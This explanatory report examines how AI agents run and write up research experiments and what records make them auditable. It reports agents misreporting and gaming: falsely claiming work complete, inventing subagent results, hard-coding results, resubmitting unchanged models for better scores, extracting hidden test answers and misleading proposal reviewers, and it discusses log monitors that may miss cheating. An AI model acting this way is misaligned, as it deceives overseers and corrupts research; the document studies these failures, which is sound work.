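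The best new models describe their experiments clearly more accurately than the others, but progress has been uneven. Claude Opus 5 met fewer of the requirements than Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 met far more than either. All of GPT-6-Astra's papers matched their code, and none reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, but one falsely claimed that work had been completed.

The type of error may be changing too. Only 2 of the 135 papers presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them, whereas hard-coded or simulated values were the most common problem in Chen and colleagues' sample. The two studies defined their categories differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

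An AI agent can wrongly report that its experiments are complete if its check repeats an earlier mistake. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program that launched the experiments left out one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, and based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs.

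GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the top-scoring author, so it may have favored its own papers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers using Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models as a group still scored higher than Anthropic's, so favoritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many papers as GPT-6-Astra had, so the total of 114 failures depends a good deal on how strict the judge is.

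Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run than the paper said. Some of the rest may also have been real, because an agent can compute a value without saving it.

Searching the files for the reported value would have missed this kind of error in 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. In one paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

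Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results files. People agreed with 78 of the 85 matches it certified. However, it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and a person could trace most of the others. If a checker can't trace a number, that is a reason to look further, but it isn't evidence that the number is false.

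None of the papers, including the accurate ones, fully met the scientist's standard, and 128 of the 135 lacked adequate versions of the files and records that the task required.

### What the logs show when the paper is accurate

A paper can report its experiments correctly and still give a poor idea of how the research went. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked one of each paper's authors to grade the result. One question was whether researchers can measure and adjust a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is becoming less accurate.

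Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for computing. Both papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders criticised the choice of experiments, the reasoning and the writing.

The team also read the agents' logs and code. They found no sign that either final paper had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. They did find five cases in which a subagent, a helper working for the main agent, had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work and caught all five before the final draft.

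This seems hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' study, in which all 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check. But Kirgis and colleagues were looking for misleading reports, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper if it breached any of a long list of requirements. The double-checking and repeated rounds of review may also have helped. And with only two papers, Kirgis and colleagues could easily have missed a less common problem.

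The logs also show how quickly the agents gave up on their best ideas. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage. The grader called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. Someone who read only the paper could have thought the negative result came from a much longer search.

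Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer had not accepted any draft in 15 rounds of revision, and they had responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance. Readers would need these details to decide how seriously to take a negative result.

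Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same weaknesses. This agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding honestly. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began testing its chosen solution on a larger scale.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. The grades don't affect the findings from the logs, but the team's interpretation of the logs does. Outsiders can check that interpretation for only one of the two questions, because the team withheld the detailed logs for the other while the original paper remained unpublished.

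## What should be saved and published from an AI-run experiment?

Auditors could check AI-written papers only where someone had kept the code, logs and results. Researchers can easily save nearly everything about an experiment run on a computer, but they have to do it while the agent is working, because some of the information disappears when the agent's session ends.

### From cell lines to model versions

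The criteria that Errington and colleagues used to rate cancer experiments are a good starting point, because each one marks a place where real replications got into trouble. Most have a close equivalent in an AI-run experiment:

| What the cancer team rated | Equivalent in an AI-run experiment |
|---|---|
| Access to the original data | Training data, test questions, and every answer the model gave |
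| Reporting of statistics | The result of each run, and how the experimenter calculated the uncertainty |
| Access to the analysis code | Scoring code, including the prompt and version of any model that acted as a judge |
| Key reagents | Model weights, private datasets and paid services |
| Clarification needed | Prompts, settings and software versions that a reader would have to guess |
| Helpfulness of the authors | The log of the agent's session |
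| Changes to the protocol | Replacements for models, packages or hardware that a later team can't get |

Models are the key reagents in an AI-run experiment. If anyone can download a model's weights, a later team can work with an exact copy, which isn't possible with a cell line. Other models run only on their developer's servers, and the developer can retire them. A team that needs a retired model may know its exact name and version and still be unable to get it, like the cancer laboratory whose supplier had discontinued an antibody. The team also can't rebuild the model the way the cancer team rebuilt a missing plasmid, because training a large model again would cost far too much and produce a different model.

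A model may later become unavailable, which is a strong reason to save every answer it gave, not just the final score. Other people can then still score the old answers by a different rule, although they can't ask the model new questions.

An AI-run experiment may involve several models, and a rerun doesn't always need all of them. Suppose an agent invents a training method and tests it on a small open model. To check the method, a later team needs the small model and the code. The team needs the agent only to check a claim about what such agents can do.

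The cancer team could at least ask the original authors about a missing detail, but nobody can question an agent session after it has ended. A new copy of the same model, shown the files and asked why the first copy chose a certain setting, would have no memory of the choice. It would have to infer a reason from the record like any other reader, and might well give a plausible one that played no part in the original decision.

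Agents can lose this information even during an experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that began a new session for every method they tried. An agent working on its thirtieth method had access to information about its earlier ones only through a memory file and a shared forum.

### What to save

To rerun an experiment, another team needs:

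- the exact version of every model, including any judge
- the scaffold, with its tools, memory and time limits
- the full text of every prompt
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words
- the random seeds for selecting data, training and generating answers
- the data as the program used them, after any filtering
- the code, and the commands that started it
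- the software environment, with the version of every package
- the type and number of processors, and how long they ran

The last entry matters because different processors can round numbers differently, so the same seed may not give exactly the same text. A later team can also use the running times to judge whether it can afford to repeat the experiment, but Salunkhe and colleagues could take computing needs directly from the text for only 20 of their 100 papers.

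With everything on that list, a team could repeat the experiment perfectly and still not know whether to believe the conclusion. To judge it, readers also need:

- the reasons for the main choices, written down at the time
- every run, including those that failed or that the agent discarded
- the original plan, and any departures from it
- how much the result varies when someone repeats the experiment
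- the full log of the agent's messages, commands and their output

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the fuller account of Anthropic's experiment with weak teachers, and it shows why the discarded runs matter. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, used the one that scored best to train the next generation of models, and then repeated the process. A paper that reported only the final model and its seed would be accurate and easy to rerun, but readers could not tell how much of the score came from luck.

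Wen and colleagues also point out that agents' logs include failed ideas by default, whereas human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed. Publishing the agents' failures therefore takes little extra work and could save others from repeating them.

### Packages that nobody listed

It is easy to record the software environment incompletely, because a program depends on many more packages than its programmer lists. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, asked three coding agents to write the same 100 programs. They told the agents to provide everything needed to run each program on a clean machine, including all packages and their versions. The researchers then installed only what the agent had listed.

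Of the 300 programs, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python and 44.0% for Java. Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Another 50 came from bugs in the code, such as wrong file paths, and 16 programs were too malformed to process.

Unlisted packages cause more trouble later. For one machine-learning project, the agent listed three packages, but the program loaded 52. Most of the other 49 install automatically because the listed packages depend on them, so the program works today. Someone who installs it in two years may get newer versions of the 49, and any of these could behave differently, as Python's random number generator did between versions 3.2 and 3.3.

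Vangala and colleagues recommend publishing a lock file, which lists the exact version of every installed package. They report that the programs their agents wrote needed, on average, 13.5 times as many packages as the agents declared. The exact figure is doubtful because they give two conflicting sets of numbers. The multiple for Python is 2.5 in one set and 12.3 in the other, and for JavaScript it is 1.0 and 9.7. The recommendation holds whichever set is right. Their agents used models from 2025, and newer models probably write fewer bugs, but an unlisted package can still change however good the code is.

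A lock file doesn't record how the program uses its packages. Chen and colleagues reprint a human researcher's proposal for training Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to be more honest. The researcher specified the slow, "eager" version of attention, the calculation a model uses to relate words to each other. Faster versions drop a cap that this family of models places on some of its internal scores. With a faster version, the program would still run and produce a result, but the missing cap would corrupt the training.

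An AI agent's write-up for the same task also specifies "eager attention" but omits the reason. A reader could take it for an arbitrary choice and switch to the faster version.

### The logbooks of the 2026 reproductions

Simply asking for a fuller record may not achieve much, as the trial of the ARRIVE checklist showed. Software that keeps the record automatically seems more promising. The volunteers who reproduced machine-learning papers in the summer of 2026 used such a system, and Hugging Face's guide had instructions for their agents on how to fill it in.

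Every logbook had the same pages in the same order: an index, a summary, a page for each of the paper's claims, and a conclusion with the files needed for a rerun. Agents started their experiments through a logging command, which saved the exact command used to run the experiment, the scripts, the output, the running time and whether the program had ended normally. It also listed any result files the program had created. Because it shortened long output, agents also had to attach their whole working folder.

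The summary included a table that compared the attempt with a full replication in scope, hardware, computing time, cost and outcome. Agents that ran only a small version of the experiment had to label the result as a toy and explain what had prevented a full attempt. Another program checked the layout before publication and blocked incomplete logbooks, but agents could override it.

When participants couldn't get or afford a model, Hugging Face (2026) also let them use a similar open model and still count the attempt as a full reproduction, as long as the paper's contribution was not the model itself. They had to record which model they had replaced, why the new one was comparable, and how the change might affect the result. This last entry is most useful if the participant writes it before seeing the outcome. In the cancer project, reviewers raised no concern about substitute cell lines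 until the replication had failed.

The template had some gaps. The guide excluded the folder of installed packages, which is sensible because such folders are large, but its list of files to include didn't mention a lock file. The logging command could capture only what an agent ran through it. Hugging Face required the full log of the agent's session only from people competing for two special prizes, so other participants could earn full marks for a claim without showing how many attempts preceded the one they reported.

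### A worked example

Suppose an agent fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further, to make it more honest. It tests the model before and after, using a separate set of 500 prompts each time, and reports that deceptive answers fell from 20% to 12%. The write-up describes the training but leaves six choices open:

| Open choice | Two reasonable options | Entry that settles it |
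|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 or 1 | Sampling settings |
| Instructions before each prompt | None, or a standard assistant prompt | Full prompts |
| Answers that refuse the request | Count as not deceptive, or leave out | Scoring code |
| Judge | Older or newer version of the same model | Model versions |
| Which saved copy of the model to test | The last, or the best on practice questions | Code and commands |
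| Version of attention | Eager or faster | Code and software environment |

With six choices left open and two options for each, the write-up fits 2⁶ = 64 different procedures. Each choice documented in the record halves that number.

Some of these choices could change the result a lot. Suppose the fine-tuned model refused 100 of its 500 prompts and gave 60 deceptive answers. Its deception rate is 12% if refusals count as not deceptive (60 out of 500), but 15% if the scorer leaves them out (60 out of 400). If the original model refused nothing, the drop from its rate of 20% is either 8 points or 5.

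Suppose the record specifies all six choices and another team follows the procedure exactly, but with a new training seed and fresh prompts. Its result will still differ by chance, for two reasons.

The first is the choice of prompts. The standard error of the drop, which measures how far it typically strays for this reason, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 500) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

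The second is the seed. Suppose the drop varies from one seed to another with a standard deviation of 3 points. Independent sources of variation combine through their squares, so each experiment has a total uncertainty of

√(2.3² + 3²) ≈ 3.8 points.

The original experiment and the rerun both have this uncertainty, so the difference between their results has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.8, or about 5.35 points. 95% of the time, that difference should be no more than 1.96 × 5.35 ≈ 10.5 points. Since the original drop was 8 points, a faithful rerun may show anything from an 18.5-point drop in deception after the training to a 2.5-point rise without contradicting the original result.

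More entries in the record can narrow this range:

| What the other team uses | What still varies | Range for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure only | Seed and prompts | −2.5 to 18.5 |
| The original prompts as well | Seed | −0.3 to 16.3 |
| The original fine-tuned weights, with fresh prompts | Prompts | 1.6 to 14.4 |
| The original weights and prompts | Almost nothing | About 8 |

The second row is slightly too narrow, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

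A team that reuses the original weights and prompts will get about 8 points even if that seed was unusually lucky. This gives the narrowest range, but the team has only checked the arithmetic for one trained model and learns almost nothing about the training method. For better evidence about the method, the experimenter has to train with more seeds and test on more prompts. If the 8 points were an average over ten seeds, and the other team also used ten, the range would be 1.1 to 14.9. With 2,000 prompts per condition as well, it would be 3.9 to 12.1.

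Recording the variation between seeds can keep readers from wrongly concluding that a replication failed. A reader who knew only about the variation between prompts would expect a rerun to find a drop of between 1.6 and 14.4 points, and would call it a failed replication if it found no drop. But a result of 0 is well within the wider range that includes variation between seeds.

The record of discarded runs could do the most to change how readers interpret the result. Suppose the agent tried five seeds on the same prompts and reported the best. The best of five typically beats the average by 1.16 standard deviations, which here is about 3.5 points. A method with an average drop of 4.5 points would then typically appear to produce a drop of about 8.

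### The list applied to a real experiment

Chen and colleagues' study is a good test of the list because AI agents ran it and its subject was alignment. For each of ten faults, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The best method for reducing deception in Gemma-2-2B closed 82% of the gap.

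Someone rerunning that method would find most of what they needed. Anyone can download Gemma-2-2B, and Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. The agent's write-up lists its public data sources, the seed (42), the learning rate, the batch size and other training settings.

A reader working from the prose alone would still have to guess at the training set, because the write-up gives its size only as "roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples". It describes the number of examples of each type, and how often to repeat some of them, as "fixed constants given in the submission", meaning the code. A monitoring model was supposed to reject any write-up that lacked a detail needed to reproduce the run, but this one passed. The team later ran an automated search of all 1,601 write-ups and found the size of the main training set in 1,449. The search may have missed it in some of the other 152.

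The system handled plans better. Agents had to describe each method and its motivation before training, without any results, and the system then froze the text. The monitor compared the text with the code, and any later edit to the code required a new approval. This should prevent much of the drift that Trehan and Chopra saw, where agents replaced a difficult method but kept its name.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the score of every method, including those they rejected, so readers can see that the winning deception method was the best of 163. They warn that picking the best of so many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. They therefore tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and in conversations with an auditing tool called Petri. Anthropic also reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average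 over several runs, so the 82% result was not luck.

The record is less complete for the comparison of the system's parts. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the full system, 17.1% without the shared forum, and 29.4% with a literature review but no internet access. Each figure comes from one run, and the team warns that repeated runs differ by more than these figures do. It doesn't state by how much, so readers can't work out how many runs a reliable comparison would need.

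Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, although their abstract states that the methods preserved the models' general capability. The scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the methods, including the deception method. The methods still passed the capability check because, with only 200 questions, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. If they had published only "pass" or "fail" for each method, readers could not have known that the scores fell.

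The study also includes a separate test that outsiders can't repeat, because it used an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained that version and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's statement that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, because that procedure is private.

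Outsiders could instead repeat a similar test that the team ran on two open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The test on each model took twelve agents a week, with eight processors per agent, or about 16,000 processor-hours. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume, the processors would cost roughly $32,000 per model, excluding the cost of the agents. A successful repeat would support the general approach, but it wouldn't show that a weaker Claude can align a stronger one.

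### Rerunning code repeats its mistakes

Rerunning the code is usually the check that takes the least effort, and it can show that the code doesn't produce a reported number. But it also repeats every mistake in the code. Each rerun of the scheming test that Bowkis and colleagues imagined would show the model the same telltale file name. Someone who rewrote the test from a description would probably choose another name, and a different result could lead them to the problem.

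People who reimplement an experiment therefore need a prose description they can follow, even when the code is public. They also need the code afterwards to trace the cause of any difference in the results, as Kohler and colleagues did. It makes sense to write the new version before reading the original code, to avoid copying its errors.

Wen and colleagues published pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English, for several of their agents' methods. In one method, two sources each guess the label of a training example, and the program gives the example much less weight if the guesses disagree, because at least one must be wrong. The outline includes this reason, so a reader can judge whether the step makes sense. But it omits several constants and the number of times the main loop repeats, so it can't replace the code or a full description.

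Neither check shows whether a method works outside the original experiment. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Anthropic's production system with Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

### Logs too long to read

Chen and colleagues had 1,601 logs, too many for a person to read in full, and each was too long for a model to read at once. They had Claude Sonnet 5 rate each section of a log for suspicious behaviour and summarise it, then summarise the summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious logs in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 (2.4%).

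In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A reader of the write-ups would probably not have noticed, since the method was legitimate.

People can also read a random sample of the logs to get some idea of how the agents behaved in general. If 39 of 1,601 logs contain cheating, a sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. To check one published claim, a reader mainly needs the log of the run behind it, so a long record is much easier to use if it has a page for each claim, as the logbooks do.

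Automated searches of the logs can miss problems. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. Logs should also be kept after the first search because a better monitor could search them again.

### When the agent writes its own record

An agent that keeps its own record can leave things out or delete them by accident, so the surrounding software should do as much of the recording as possible and store the files where the agent can't change them. Wen and colleagues kept shared findings and copies of the agents' code outside the agents' workspaces for this reason. In Chen and colleagues' study, only the evaluator could read the hidden test data, and it calculated the scores.

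Records that the agent doesn't control can reveal what it fails to mention. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. If the scoring server saves every submission, an auditor can look for pairs of submissions that differ in a single answer. But secure storage doesn't protect against hard-coded scores like those in the FABSCORE audit, so auditors also need the code.

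Only the agent can give the reasons for its choices. If it records them before the run, it can't adapt them to fit the result, but they may still be false. In 8 of the 39 confirmed cases, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal. In one, the agent planned to copy a pattern from a benchmark and defend it as a generic kind of pressure. Readers should check stated reasons against what the agent did, much as Salunkhe and colleagues' auditor treated each agent's final report as unverified and traced its numbers back to the runs.

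### What developers can't release

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the record. Weights are commercially valuable, a collection of successful jailbreaks could help attackers, and logs may contain passwords or personal data. These reasons don't justify withholding everything, since a developer that can't release a model can often still publish the scoring code, the number of runs, the result of each, and a list of what it withheld and why.

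The developer can also publish a checksum for each withheld file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they are altered. An inspector who gets access later can then confirm that the file is the one from the experiment. For a result that matters to safety, the developer could let an independent evaluator rerun the test on its own machines, with the original model and the full logs. Until someone does this for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own report of the 65% figure.
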